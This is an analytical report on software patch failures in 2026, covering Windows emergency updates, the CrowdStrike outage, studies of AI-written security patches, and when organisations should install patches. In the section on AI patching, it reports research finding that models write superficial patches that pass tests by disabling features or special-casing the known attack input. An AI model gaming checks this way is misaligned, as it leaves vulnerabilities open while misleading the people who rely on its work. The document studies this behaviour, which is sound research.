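Microsoft's regular Windows update of 13 January 2026 caused several problems, including failed sign-ins to remote desktops. Four days later, Microsoft announced an out-of-band repair in *Take Action* (2026). Organisations that used the affected features and had not yet installed the 13 January update could install the repair instead.

A second out-of-band update on 24 January fixed programs that froze or showed errors when they opened or saved files in cloud storage such as OneDrive or Dropbox. Outlook could also hang if a user kept its mail files on OneDrive.

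Press accounts disagree about what caused this second group of faults. Neowin's *Microsoft's emergency patch broke Windows 11/10 further, KB5078127 KB5078132 fix out* attributes them to the first emergency update, released on 17 January. But the Microsoft changelog it reproduces attributes them to updates "released on and after January 13, 2026". The faults were therefore already in the regular update, and the emergency update carried them forward because Windows updates are cumulative.

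Some organisations skipped the 13 January update and went straight to the emergency one, as Microsoft had suggested. Their programs would have started freezing only after the emergency update, which could explain why it was mistaken for the cause.

Microsoft introduced the cloud-storage fault in a regular monthly update, before the four days of emergency work. The emergency update failed to remove the fault but didn't cause it, so this is not a good example of a rushed fix doing damage. Microsoft listed no known problems with the second emergency update on Windows 10. On Windows 11 it listed one, a password icon that could disappear from the lock screen, and that fault dated from an optional update in August 2025.

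### Repairs and emergency fixes

An out-of-band update can close a security hole or repair a bad update, so counting these updates doesn't measure how often updates break things. These are six clear examples from 2026. The details for 19 April come from Microsoft's *Windows message center*, for 19 May from CyberScoop's *Microsoft breaks Patch Tuesday record with 206 vulnerabilities*, and for October from Schell's (2026) *November 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast*.

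| Date | Purpose | Type |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 17 January | Fix problems caused by the 13 January Windows update | Repair |
| 24 January | Fix programs that froze when using cloud storage | Repair |
| 19 April | Fix failed installations and repeated restarts on Windows servers | Repair |
| 19 May | Fix a flaw in Microsoft Defender that attackers were using | Security |
| 25 October | Fix a flaw in how .NET, a set of programming tools, handles compressed data | Security |
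| 26 October | Stop Windows trusting seven certificates whose keys had been compromised | Security |

The list may be missing some updates, so the even split between repairs and security updates may not hold for the whole year. It also can't show whether out-of-band updates have become more common since 2025. Microsoft's warning in May was about future updates, and two examples from October are too few to confirm it.

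After Microsoft's 14 April update, some domain controllers, the servers that check who may log in to a company's network, restarted repeatedly. Some Windows Server 2025 machines could not install the update, which left them without its security fixes. Microsoft released repairs five days later.

Microsoft fixed other faults only in a scheduled release. It withdrew an optional Windows update of 26 March and released another on 31 March. Its June security update fixed crashes that had followed an earlier update, according to Petri's *Microsoft June 2026 Patch Tuesday Updates* (2026). The September update broke some connections through Always On VPN, which links employees' computers to their company's network. The October update left some users unable to turn Smart App Control, a security feature, on or off.

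Microsoft fixed the September and October faults in an optional preview update near the end of October. A company that installed only the monthly security updates would have waited until 10 November for the VPN repair, nine weeks after the faulty update. Without a workaround, it would have had to choose between working VPN connections and the security fixes in the September and October updates.

Some security updates break features deliberately. In April, Microsoft turned off a feature for installing Windows on many computers without supervision, because an attacker could intercept a file that the feature sent over the network. Administrators could turn it back on, but Microsoft advised against it. Microsoft phased in its fix for a flaw in Kerberos, a system for checking logins, to avoid breaking old software. It changed the default encryption in April and planned to enforce the change in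 July. This gave companies time to find software that would stop working, but left some systems on weaker encryption for three more months.

### More fixes, more chances to break something

Suppose an update contains *n* fixes, and each has the same probability *p* of breaking something, independently of the others. The chance that the update breaks at least one thing is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance grows with *n*, so updates with more fixes can be more likely to break something even if each fix is less likely to.

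The next table applies the formula to the number of Windows vulnerabilities in the August and November releases. The failure rates are invented for illustration.

| Windows release | Fixes | Chance that each fix breaks something | Chance that the update breaks something |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August | 236 | 1 in 1,000 | 21% |
| November, same reliability | 726 | 1 in 1,000 | 52% |
| November, twice the reliability | 726 | 1 in 2,000 | 30% |

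In the last row, Microsoft has halved the failure rate of its fixes, yet the update is still more likely to break something than the August update. Updates can therefore become riskier for customers even as individual fixes improve. The real chances will differ because not every flaw affects every version of Windows, and several fixes may depend on the same code.

Li and Paxson estimate that about 5% of open-source security fixes introduce new faults. At that rate, the November Windows update would contain about 35 new faults, and practically every monthly update would break something for somebody, whether it held 100 fixes or 700. The share of updates with a known fault would therefore be a poor measure of quality. Counting faults per thousand fixes and recording how many machines each fault affected would be better.

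By that measure, the known record shows no sign of a decline in quality. The September and October releases together covered 2,387 vulnerabilities, and Schell describes one fault from each release. January's update caused at least two faults, when Microsoft's releases covered closer to a hundred vulnerabilities than a thousand. The comparison is rough because some of the vulnerabilities were not in Windows and minor faults may never reach the news. But at January's rate of faults per fix, the September and October releases should have caused dozens of known faults.

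This comparison leaves out incomplete fixes. Microsoft could be getting better at avoiding regressions while still shipping fixes that can be bypassed, as it did with the Windows Shell flaw it patched in February.

A fault in a large cumulative update does more harm because it holds back more fixes. A company that could not install the Windows update because it broke an essential program would have missed fixes for up to 726 vulnerabilities in November, compared with up to 236 in August. Microsoft can sometimes avoid this with Known Issue Rollback, which switches off one faulty change and leaves the rest of the update in place, as it did for the missing password icon. Microsoft uses this method only for non-security changes, because switching off a security fix would reopen the vulnerability.

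A problem can also delay a whole month's updates. In February 2017, Microsoft postponed that month's updates after finding a last-minute problem, as MSPoweruser's *Microsoft delays Patch Tuesday updates due to a last minute issue* reported that day. Most of the fixes did not come out until March. The October 2026 release was the largest ever, but it was only about two and a half hours late.

### CrowdStrike and delivery without stages

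The best-known failure of a fast update happened on 19 July 2024, when a file from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. CrowdStrike's Falcon program watches computers for signs of an attack, and the company regularly sends it small files like this one that describe new attack methods. Microsoft estimated that the file affected 8.5 million computers, fewer than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks.

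CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had reached millions of machines, and many of them could not stay running long enough to receive the fix, so people had to repair them by hand.

The new file required Falcon to examine 21 pieces of information, but the program supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the missing item, it read memory outside the list, and because this part of Falcon ran inside the Windows kernel, the whole computer crashed. Earlier files had not used the 21st item, so the mismatch had gone unnoticed, and an error in CrowdStrike's automatic checker let the new file through.

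CrowdStrike already released new versions of the Falcon program in stages, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. Neither precaution applied to the files describing attacks, because the company wanted them to reach everyone quickly. If it had first sent the faulty file to 1% of the 8.5 million machines that crashed and waited an hour or two, only about 85,000 would have crashed.

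Afterwards, CrowdStrike added more tests and a check to stop Falcon from reading past the end of the list. It also began releasing these files in stages and gave customers more control over when to install them. The case shows how much damage a vendor can do by sending a change to every machine at once, as Cloudflare did on a smaller scale while protecting customers from the React flaw. It is not evidence of how often fixes fail, because the faulty file was not a security patch.

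During an attack, staging leaves the machines in the last group exposed the longest. But the stages don't have to last weeks. A crash that happens as soon as a computer receives an update will show up in the first group within minutes, while a fault like the one in Always On VPN may take days of ordinary use to find. Vendors that shorten their stages to keep ahead of attackers can still catch immediate crashes, but they will miss more of the faults that take days to find.

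## Can AI write and check fixes well enough to offset the pressure?

For a few dollars, AI tools can write a patch that stops a known attack. In careful tests, though, at least 40% of the patches from leading models left part of the vulnerability open or changed how the program behaved. Companies that use AI to repair real software report far fewer failures, but they have people and automatic checks reviewing the patches before users get them, and those people are running short of time.

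### What a fix has to pass

A sound fix meets five conditions:

1. The changed code compiles, so the program can run.
2. The program passes the project's existing tests.
3. The known attack no longer works.
4. No other route to the same flaw works.
5. The program otherwise behaves as it should.

A computer can check the first three in minutes. The last two concern every possible input, which no finite set of tests can cover. A model that can see the tests and the known attack may also write a patch that handles those and little else. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) lists ways this can happen, such as disabling the affected feature or treating the one known input as a special case. AI developers increasingly train models on attempts that passed such tests, so if superficial patches pass, later models can become more likely to write them.

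A patch can pass a project's existing tests and still let the known attack through. In *Why LLMs Fail*, Al-Maamari (2026) had one of Google's Gemini Flash models write 319 patches for 64 Java vulnerabilities. The model got a short prompt and could not run its code. Of the 112 patches that compiled and passed all of the project's tests, 33 (29%) did not stop the known attack. That left 79 working patches, or 24.8% of the 319. Al-Maamari calls these correct but did not test other ways to exploit the same flaws. The model did best on endless loops, where 45% of its patches worked, and none of its 40 patches for missing input checks worked.

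In *PatchBench*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the last two conditions with stronger models that could run programs and try again. They collected 213 vulnerabilities in C and C++ software, moved them into newer versions of the programs and altered the surrounding code so that the models couldn't repeat fixes they had seen in training. On an older benchmark, about a quarter of AI-written patches had closely resembled the developers' own.

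For each vulnerability, Shen and colleagues used fuzzing, which automatically generates huge numbers of inputs, to produce both harmless inputs and variants of the known attack. A patch had to stop every variant and, on the harmless inputs, give the same output as a human fix that the researchers had checked by hand. The table shows six of the 11 systems they tested. The last three reached the top places in the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US military research agency DARPA.

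| System | Stopped the known attack | Stopped the variants too | Also preserved behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis | 92.0% | 70.9% | 48.4% |
| Buttercup | 72.3% | 58.2% | 42.7% |
| RoboDuck | 46.5% | 39.9% | 29.6% |

Codex wrote 81 patches that stopped the known attack but failed the fuller tests. In 41 of them, it added a narrow check near where the program crashed, although the mistake was elsewhere. Buttercup got rid of one crash by deleting a feature that extracts information about encrypted connections. When Shen and colleagues raised the spending limit from $5 to $25 per vulnerability, Codex's score rose only from 59.2% to 61.5%.

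These vulnerabilities were harder than average, because Shen and colleagues chose only those whose correct fix lay outside the functions named in the crash report. That was true of 92 of the 300 vulnerabilities in the older benchmark, so the same systems would probably do better on a typical sample. But a manual review found that about 7% of the Codex and Atlantis patches that passed every check still left part of the underlying mistake in place.

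### The 1Password study

Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, at the password manager company 1Password, got much worse results from similar models. They tested the models on six recently disclosed vulnerabilities whose complete fixes required changes in several files, functions or paths through the code. One was Copy Fail, and the others were in Chrome, the mail server Exim, the messaging software ActiveMQ, Google's Gemini CLI coding tool and Spring AI, a toolkit for Java programmers.

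In 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), ChatGPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each wrote 540 patches per vulnerability, 6,480 in total. An attempt cost between two and three dollars on average. The researchers excluded 400 attempts in which a model seemed to have looked up the real fix, leaving 6,080.

| Outcome | Share of the 6,080 patches |
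| --- | --- |
| Fixed the flaw and changed nothing else | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but also changed other behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw open, added a new vulnerability, or both | 53.9% |

The researchers had expected more than 67% of the patches to fall in the first row. Underhill (2026), in *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time*, also reports that 49.3% of the patches left the flaw reachable by at least one route.

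Some prompts contained wrong information about the cause of the flaw or how to fix it. Underhill gives a success rate of 65.0% with accurate guidance, 50.4% with none and 15.2% with wrong guidance. Models often followed bad advice even when running the program produced evidence against it. Developers who are unsure of the cause may do better to leave their guess out of the prompt.

1Password's own account gives only 31% for accurate guidance, against Underhill's 65.0%. The 65.0% probably counts every patch that closed the flaw, and the 31% only those that changed nothing else. Underhill's three rates average 43.5%, close to the 46.1% of all patches that closed the flaw and far from the 26.0% that did so without changing other behaviour. For wrong guidance, however, 1Password gives 15%, almost the same as Underhill. Both figures can be right only if hardly any of the successful patches produced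 with wrong guidance changed other behaviour, so 1Password may have mixed the two measures.

If 31% is right, accurate guidance raised the rate of clean fixes by only five percentage points, so misleading prompts explain little of why the rate was low. The difficulty of the vulnerabilities probably matters more. The models wrote thousands of patches, but for only six vulnerabilities, all with complicated fixes, so the study can't show how often AI would fail on more typical, small fixes.

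More than a third of the successful patches were fragile because they blocked the way to a dangerous operation but left the operation itself in place. In Spring AI, for example, the models often filtered the user's input when they should have replaced the unsafe component that processed it. 1Password's *Off-by-1 Labs* reports that 17% of all patches fixed the flaw robustly. Underhill quotes Hoodlet as saying that 17% of the clean fixes were robust, which would be only about 4% of all patches. The figure of 17% of all patches fits the other results better, because if 37.5% of the clean fixes were fragile, the remaining clean fixes would be about 16% of all patches.

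The grading is another weakness. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, a hostile critique that cites the paper section by section, reports that the two models under test also graded the patches. Their grades matched the researchers' own review only 65.9% of the time. Some grading errors made AI look better than it was. The models reintroduced a small counting error in 248 of the Copy Fail patches, and the graders caught it in only 24. If the other 224 counted as new vulnerabilities, the share of patches that added one would rise from 4.5% to about 8%.

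According to flyingpenguin, human developers had made the same counting error in the kernel's own fix for Copy Fail, and the maintainers corrected it in the next change. The study didn't test human programmers on the six vulnerabilities under the same conditions, so it can't show that AI is worse at fixing them than people are.

### How would human fixes do in the same tests?

These failure rates aren't directly comparable with Li and Paxson's estimate that 11% of human security fixes were bad. That estimate counts failures that developers later noticed and repaired, whereas researchers deliberately attacked the AI-written patches.

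Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2026) tested official fixes in a similar way in *P2Patch*. They wrote their own attacks on each of 101 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java programs. For 40 of the 101, at least one attack still worked after the official fix. They call these gaps candidates because some may not matter in practice, but developers later closed 14 gaps of this kind. One was in plexus-utils, a Java library that unpacks archives. Its developers fixed the original flaw in 2016 and closed the remaining gap more than nine years later.

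A 40% rate of possible gaps is far above 11% and close to the failure rates of the best systems in PatchBench. This suggests that much of the apparent difference between AI and human fixes comes from how thoroughly people check them. The two tests used different vulnerabilities and rules, so they don't show that AI has caught up with human developers.

### Using AI to attack the patch before release

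In its reply to the 1Password study, Anthropic recommended checking patches by running them instead of just reading them, with human experts as the final reviewers. Iranmanesh and colleagues built a system that automates the running. One AI agent demonstrates the reported flaw, and a second writes a patch. The first agent then attacks the patched program, and if it succeeds, the second must revise the patch to stop the new attack as well, for up to four rounds. A separate program runs the attacks and records what happens, so neither agent judges its own success.

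In 41 of the 101 runs, the attacking agent got past a patch that had already stopped the original attack. A developer who tested only against that attack would have released all 41 patches. Some of the new attacks may have been minor variations on old ones, since the researchers did not automatically check how different they were.

Iranmanesh and colleagues compared the final patches with ones that the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had written in a single attempt, testing both against attacks that neither agent had seen. The final patches stopped every attack that the official fix stops for 76 of 101 vulnerabilities, up from 65 with the single-attempt patches. The average cost rose from $0.45 to $2.09 per vulnerability. That is very little compared with the cost of an emergency second patch, and it lets a vendor in a hurry scrutinize a fix without many extra days of human work. But failing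 to find an attack doesn't prove that none exists, and in four runs the attacking agent was still getting past the patch in the last round.

AI can also judge a patch by reading it, with mixed results. *SoK*, a survey of AI in vulnerability research (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), cites a benchmark in which a model's verdict on real fixes matched a careful human reading 85% of the time. The graders in the 1Password study reached 65.9%.

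If AI writes 100 patches and 59 are sound, as in Codex's PatchBench result, a checker that is right 85% of the time for both sound and bad patches would approve about 50 sound patches and 6 bad ones. About 11% of the approved patches would be bad. With a checker that is right 66% of the time, 26% would be bad.

This calculation assumes that the checker's mistakes are independent of the writer's, but a model that checks its own work may overlook the same problems both times. In CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken*, Tim Jarrett of the security company Veracode similarly recommends reviewing code with a different tool from the one that wrote it.

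### Repairing real software

In the AI Cyber Challenge, automated systems found and patched flaws without human help, but the organisers had planted those flaws in open-source projects. Shen and colleagues cite a later study that examined patches from Claude Code and the team behind Atlantis and found that 16% to 38% were wrong even though they could pass every automatic check.

Other AI tools have produced fixes for software in daily use. Google's repair agent, CodeMender, had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects by October 2025, Lbath and colleagues report. Maintainers also accepted all the Linux fixes submitted from PortGPT, an agent that backports existing fixes, adapting them to older kernel versions. Missing backports left many machines exposed to Copy Fail, so backporting may be one of the more useful jobs for AI. It is also easier than writing a new fix, because a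 human has already worked out the repair.

OpenAI reports that its work with 41 open-source projects had produced 263 patches by August 2026, and that maintainers had accepted 143 of them (54%). Lbath and colleagues give a 69% acceptance rate for patches from Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme, in November. Neither rate measures how many patches are sound, because maintainers may not have reviewed some of the unaccepted patches yet and may have accepted patches with gaps that nobody has found.

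OpenAI's Defense Factory, a system that finds flaws, writes patches and tests them, has the lowest published failure rate. According to Lbath and colleagues, OpenAI and its partners rolled back 0.53% of the fixes. The system gives reviewers the tested patches along with the evidence, then tests each fix again after release, according to OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing*.

This is encouraging evidence about regressions but weaker evidence about incomplete fixes. Those tend to be found much later, and a company that finds a gap normally adds a second fix instead of removing the first. The figure also comes from the company that sells the system.

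Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives selected organisations access to its restricted Mythos models so they can secure their software. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote in the project's first update that progress was now "limited by how quickly we can verify, disclose, and patch". By November, outside maintainers had fixed 464 (25%) of the 1,871 flaws that a security firm had reviewed before Anthropic reported them, and 165 (5%) of the 3,216 that Anthropic had sent them directly.

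### Does AI help defenders more than attackers?

Schneier thinks it does, and offered Microsoft's record patch volumes in September as a good example. When a vendor finds and fixes a flaw first, attackers can't use it against updated machines. Frank Rietta, a reader who partly disagreed, replied that even a week would be very fast for most development teams he knew, while attackers may now need only hours.

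Microsoft may not be typical, because it owns its code, employs the people who write the fixes and can send updates to users directly. Lbath and colleagues found that the number of CVE records that vendors and projects issued for their own software rose 2.8 times between 2025 and 2026, compared with 1.6 times for records from outside researchers and other third parties. They conclude that code owners have probably gained the most from AI so far.

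Volunteers who maintain a shared component get the reports but lack the staff to handle them. In the programmes that Lbath and colleagues examined, maintainers had fixed 5% to 26% of the flaws that outsiders reported in bulk, and 58% to 94% of those from programmes that selected their reports more carefully. Even between 2019 and 2023, before AI was finding many bugs, maintainers fixed only 26% of the reports from syzbot, an automated Linux testing system, within 90 days. But a low rate leaves far more flaws unfixed when there are several times as many reports.

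Public records so far show no clear advantage for attackers or defenders. Lbath and colleagues found that vendors' median time to fix flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. For vulnerabilities that CISA listed as exploited within 90 days of publication, the median time to listing stayed between two and five days from 2022 to 2026. Defenders may be handling many more flaws at the same speed, or most attackers may not yet be using AI on a large scale.

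Defenders could keep up by letting AI write more of the code and people review less of it. Ordinary software development offers some evidence on this. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that told its staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The developers reached the target ten months later. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, nor did the number of repairs after release.

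These were ordinary changes, and most were not security fixes. As with the Defense Factory, a flat reversal rate is weak evidence about incomplete security fixes. The gains were also mostly in newer code, with very little improvement in the company's older code. Many serious vulnerabilities, including Copy Fail, have been in old code.

The extra work fell on reviewers, who each had to handle about twice as many changes. Automatic reviews soon covered more of the code than human ones, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar pattern across 224 organisations that work on AI. By June 2026, human reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per line on AI-assisted changes as they had on changes in early 2024. For changes made without AI, the figure was 46%, so reviewers had less attention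 to spare for those too.

Jarrett thinks AI-written patches should go through the same review as any other change, but accepts that people may not be able to read them all. He expects human reviewers in most cases only to confirm that an automatic check went well, and to look closely when it did not. The safety of these patches would then depend heavily on how often the automatic check is wrong. Lbath and colleagues found that, for security fixes in real software, most of the evidence on how often these checks are wrong comes from the companies that build the checkers.

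## When should an organisation install a patch that might be faulty?

An organisation that receives a patch can't tell for certain whether it is sound. Installing it at once risks an outage, but waiting for other users to find any faults leaves the organisation exposed to attack. When attackers are already using a vulnerability against systems open to the internet, even a few days' wait is hard to justify. For most other vulnerabilities a short delay adds little risk, but it protects mainly against patches that break something, and much less against patches that fail to fix the vulnerability.

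### A falling risk and a rising one

The classic study, *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* (Beattie, Arnold and colleagues, 2002), examined 136 CVE entries from 1999 to 2001. Of these, 24 had no patch to assess. The other 112 entries had patches, and vendors later revised or withdrew 20 of them (18%). Vendors issued 19 replacements, three of which were also faulty and had to be replaced. Co-author Adam Shostack later summed up the finding as about one patch in six.

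The vendors took a median of 17.5 days to announce that a patch was bad. The average was 64.2 days because a few faults took much longer to emerge, including one that took 500 days. In 16 of the 20 cases, the vendor released the replacement with the announcement, so an administrator who had waited could install it directly.

A patch is good or bad from the day of its release, but people learn which only by using it. The chance that a patch is bad without anyone having noticed, p_fail(t), therefore falls with the number of days *t* since release. The chance that attackers break into an unpatched system, p_breach(t), rises as they learn of the flaw and share tools. Beattie and colleagues advise installing on the first day when

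p_fail(t) × cost of recovering from a bad patch ≤ p_breach(t) × cost of recovering from a break-in.

They leave out the cost of the installation itself, on the grounds that vendors were making it ever cheaper.

The researchers had data on the chance that a patch is faulty (p_fail) but not on the chance of a breach (p_breach), which differs from site to site. The closest evidence they found was a Honeynet Project experiment that put deliberately vulnerable machines online. An old Linux system with months-old flaws could last as little as a few days before it was compromised. Without breach data, they looked only at how quickly vendors had resolved the security issues in their sample. That curve bent at about 10 and 30 days, so they suggested installing patches at one of those points.

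The well-known advice to wait 10 or 30 days therefore doesn't account for attackers. It also rests on only 20 faulty patches, and according to the study behind it, the bends might be accidents of the sample. By day 10, vendors had announced at most half of the faults. Waiting a month was also less dangerous then, because attacks peaked long after the patch came out, as an earlier study of reported incidents had found.

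### An example with invented numbers

The table shows the expected cost of installing a patch on different days, using invented numbers. Suppose a new patch has a 10% chance of breaking something, and the chance that it contains an undiscovered fault halves every five days. Recovering from a bad patch costs $20,000, and recovering from a break-in costs $100,000. The chance of a break-in is 0.1% for each day without the patch, so each day of waiting costs $100 on average.

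| Day of installation | Expected cost of a bad patch | Total with a 0.1% daily chance of a break-in | Total with 0.2% | Total with 0.5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 | **$2,000** |
| 2 | $1,516 | $1,716 | **$1,916** | $2,516 |
| 5 | $1,000 | $1,500 | $2,000 | $3,500 |
| 7 | $758 | **$1,458** | $2,158 | $4,258 |
| 10 | $500 | $1,500 | $2,500 | $5,500 |
| 30 | $31 | $3,031 | $6,031 | $15,031 |

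If the chance of a break-in is 0.1% a day, the best day to install the patch is day 7. Waiting from day 6 to day 7 lowers the expected cost of a bad patch by $113 and adds $100 of attack risk. Waiting one more day would add another $100 of risk but lower the expected cost of a bad patch by only $98. At 0.2% a day, the best day is day 2. At 0.5%, the organisation should install the patch at once, even though it is just as likely to be faulty.

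The total cost is lowest when one cost falls as fast as the other rises, which can happen well before the two costs are equal. Beattie and colleagues write that the total risk is lowest where they are equal. An organisation that follows this rule can wait too long when attacks are likely. At 0.1% the rule is nearly right, since the costs meet shortly after day 7. At 0.2% they meet on day 5, when the total is no lower than on day 0 and higher than on day 2. At 0.5% the organisation would wait until day 3, at a total cost of about $2,820 instead of $2,000.

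### What the calculation leaves out

The formula treats a bad patch as something an organisation has to recover from, but an incomplete fix usually breaks nothing. Installing it does little immediate harm and may stop the attack that is going around. The harm comes later, if the owner believes the hole is closed and drops other precautions. Zyxel network switches running the company's June firmware, for example, were up to date but still vulnerable to the exploit.

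Waiting also does little to reveal incomplete fixes, which often go unnoticed for months. An organisation that waits ten days for reports that a patch is incomplete will usually hear nothing, and it will be exposed to the whole flaw in the meantime.

A single waiting period can't suit every system. Beattie and colleagues point out that attackers are less likely to reach a private server behind a firewall than a controversial public website. In the invented example, if the daily chance of a break-in were 0.01%, the best day to install the patch would be day 24. Ioannidis, Pym and Williams later built an economic model that treats the timing separately for users' computers and for the network.

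Internal systems are safer only while attackers remain outside the network. ThreatRoundup's *CISA Gives Agencies Three Days to Shut the Cisco Expressway Hole* (2026) describes a break-in through Expressway, a Cisco product that connects calls across a company's firewall. The attackers took control of two internet-facing machines, then moved from those to two internal ones.

For some systems, there is never a good time to install a patch. The owner may be unable to restart a machine that has to run continuously, or the maker may no longer issue updates. Beattie and colleagues mention medical systems that regulators had certified in one known configuration. Their model doesn't consider switching off a vulnerable service, because they think an organisation that can do without a service probably shouldn't be running it.

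Delay also depends on other people installing the patch first and reporting its faults, which the paper mentions only in a footnote. If everybody waited ten days, they would know almost as little on day 10 as on day 0.

People within one organisation may also disagree about when to install a patch because they are responsible for different risks. In slides from 2005, Shostack noted that employers judge IT staff on uptime and security staff on break-ins. IT staff therefore have reason to delay a patch and security staff have reason to hurry it, whatever the total cost.

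### Staging, rollback and updates without a restart

With a staged rollout, an organisation can find faults on its own machines instead of relying on other people to find them. The first group of machines has to be big enough to be likely to include an affected one. If a fault affects one machine in 100, a random group of 50 has a 39% chance of including at least one affected machine, while a group of 300 has a 95% chance. The group also has to be varied, because a fault that only affects an unusual printer driver won't appear if no machine in the group has that driver.

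Figures on how many faults these first groups catch are scarce. The 2002 data give only a rough idea of the time needed. Vendors announced the first fault after one day, but took more than two weeks to announce half of the faults. Users must often have noticed a problem before the vendor announced it, so a watchful organisation might find faults sooner.

Automatic rollback reduces the cost of a bad patch by returning the machine to the previous version if the new one doesn't start or fails a check. If rollback cut that cost from $20,000 to $2,000 in the invented example, installing at once would become the cheapest choice even when the daily chance of a break-in is 0.1%. Good rollback can therefore speed up patching more than a stricter deadline can.

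Rolling back a faulty patch brings back the vulnerability it fixed, and it can't undo every kind of damage. Beattie and colleagues give the example of a patch that corrupts stored files for a year before anyone notices, which could be worse than a break-in.

Hotpatching removes the need to schedule a restart, a common reason for delay. In May 2026 Microsoft began turning it on by default for eligible computers that organisations manage through its Intune service, but it paused hotpatching that autumn. Hotpatching does not make a patch less likely to be faulty, and an organisation that installs patches sooner because of it has less time to hear about faults.

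### How fast do organisations install patches?

The 2026 edition of Verizon's yearly data breach study covers more than 13,000 organisations, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point*. In 2025 these organisations completely fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43.

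Some of the data came from Qualys, which sells tools for managing vulnerabilities. Abbasi (2026), writing for Qualys in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, reports that 35% of instances (one vulnerability on one system) were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27% in 2024. But the median time from detection to repair, according to Abbasi, was still nine days.

The medians of 9 and 43 days probably differ because they measure different things. If a company patches 99 of its 100 affected servers within nine days but forgets the last one for six weeks, the typical server is patched within nine days but the complete fix takes six weeks. Security Point Break (2026) reports from the same Verizon study that 60% to 70% of known exploited vulnerabilities were still open a week after detection, which is compatible with a median of nine days.

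Abbasi blames the amount of work rather than a lack of effort. The number of instances in the Qualys data grew from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years, and organisations closed more of them in 2025 than ever before. Qualys has an interest in this explanation because it sells automated repair as the remedy. Some of the growth could also come from more customers or more thorough scanning. But the workload did grow for the median organisation in Verizon's study, which had 16 KEV vulnerabilities to patch, up from 11.

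Most of these delays are not the deliberate kind that Beattie and colleagues had in mind. Testing a patch for ten days adds risk but may reveal faults. An organisation that leaves the patch in a queue for 43 days takes more risk and may still install it untested.

### Shorter official deadlines

On 10 June 2026 CISA replaced its rules for US federal agencies with directive BOD 26-04. One reason it gave was that AI may further shorten the time between a patch's release and exploitation of the flaw it fixes (CISA, 2026). The old rules mostly set deadlines of 14 to 21 days for KEV vulnerabilities, according to *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補*, an article on the Taiwanese news site iThome (陳, 2026).

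The new deadline depends on four questions, which Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, sets out:

- Can people reach the system from outside the agency's network?
- Is the vulnerability in the KEV catalog?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Does the attack give total or only partial control?

The four answers lead to a deadline of 3, 14 or 60 days, or to a repair at the next major upgrade. As 陳 explains, a vulnerability gets the three-day deadline if attackers are exploiting it on an exposed system and can either automate the attack or gain total control. The three days include weekends.

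In the most urgent cases, agencies also have to check whether someone has broken in, because a patch doesn't remove an attacker already inside. Inside Privacy reports that CISA's guidance recommends collecting evidence and then installing critical patches within 24 hours of a flaw's listing. That leaves very little time for testing.

The directive also slows some patches down. At one large agency that CISA analysed, only 1% of vulnerabilities fell into the three-day group, while 60% could wait for the next upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. This is a step towards the selective approach that the trade-off favours, because not rushing the 60% can give staff more time to check the urgent 1%.

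Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV section at CISA, expected three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubted that more than a hundred agencies could meet them. He was right about the frequency. On 5 December, 0dayNews' *CISA KEV remediation deadlines* listed 13 deadlines between 30 November and 17 December, of which seven allowed three days and six allowed 14. This is consistent with the 1% figure, which is a share of all vulnerabilities, not just those under attack.

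Agencies do not have to meet the directive's timelines in full until 7 December, 180 days after it was issued. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for government use, set the same date for its new rules for those services. It is therefore too early to tell whether agencies can meet the timelines, or whether trying to will lead them to install more faulty patches.

CISA was already setting very short deadlines in the autumn. On Friday 20 November it listed four vulnerabilities, including the Expressway flaw, with a deadline of Monday the 23rd (Trent, 2026, *Security Check-in Quick Hits*). But CISA's deadlines run from the date it lists a flaw, which can be far from the date the vendor releases the patch.

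The next table gives four examples. The date for PHP comes from DiMolfetta's *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (2026). The date for Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs on servers, comes from Rojas's *CISA sets November 10 deadline for high-severity Node.js flaw* (2026). The date for BroadWorks, Cisco's telephone software for network operators, comes from The Hacker News' *Cisco BroadWorks and Openwave Flaws Actively Exploited Despite Available Patches* (2026).

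| Software | Patch released | CISA's deadline | Days between them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PHP | 21 October | 29 October | 8 |
| Node.js | 21 October | 10 November | 20 |
| Cisco Expressway | 21 October | 23 November | 33 |
| Cisco BroadWorks | August | 24 November | At least 85 |

An agency that began testing the Expressway patch on the day of its release had a month before the listing started the three-day deadline. It could have followed the old advice to wait ten days and still finished long before then. A three-day deadline forces an agency to install an untested patch only if the patch is new or the agency has ignored it until the listing.

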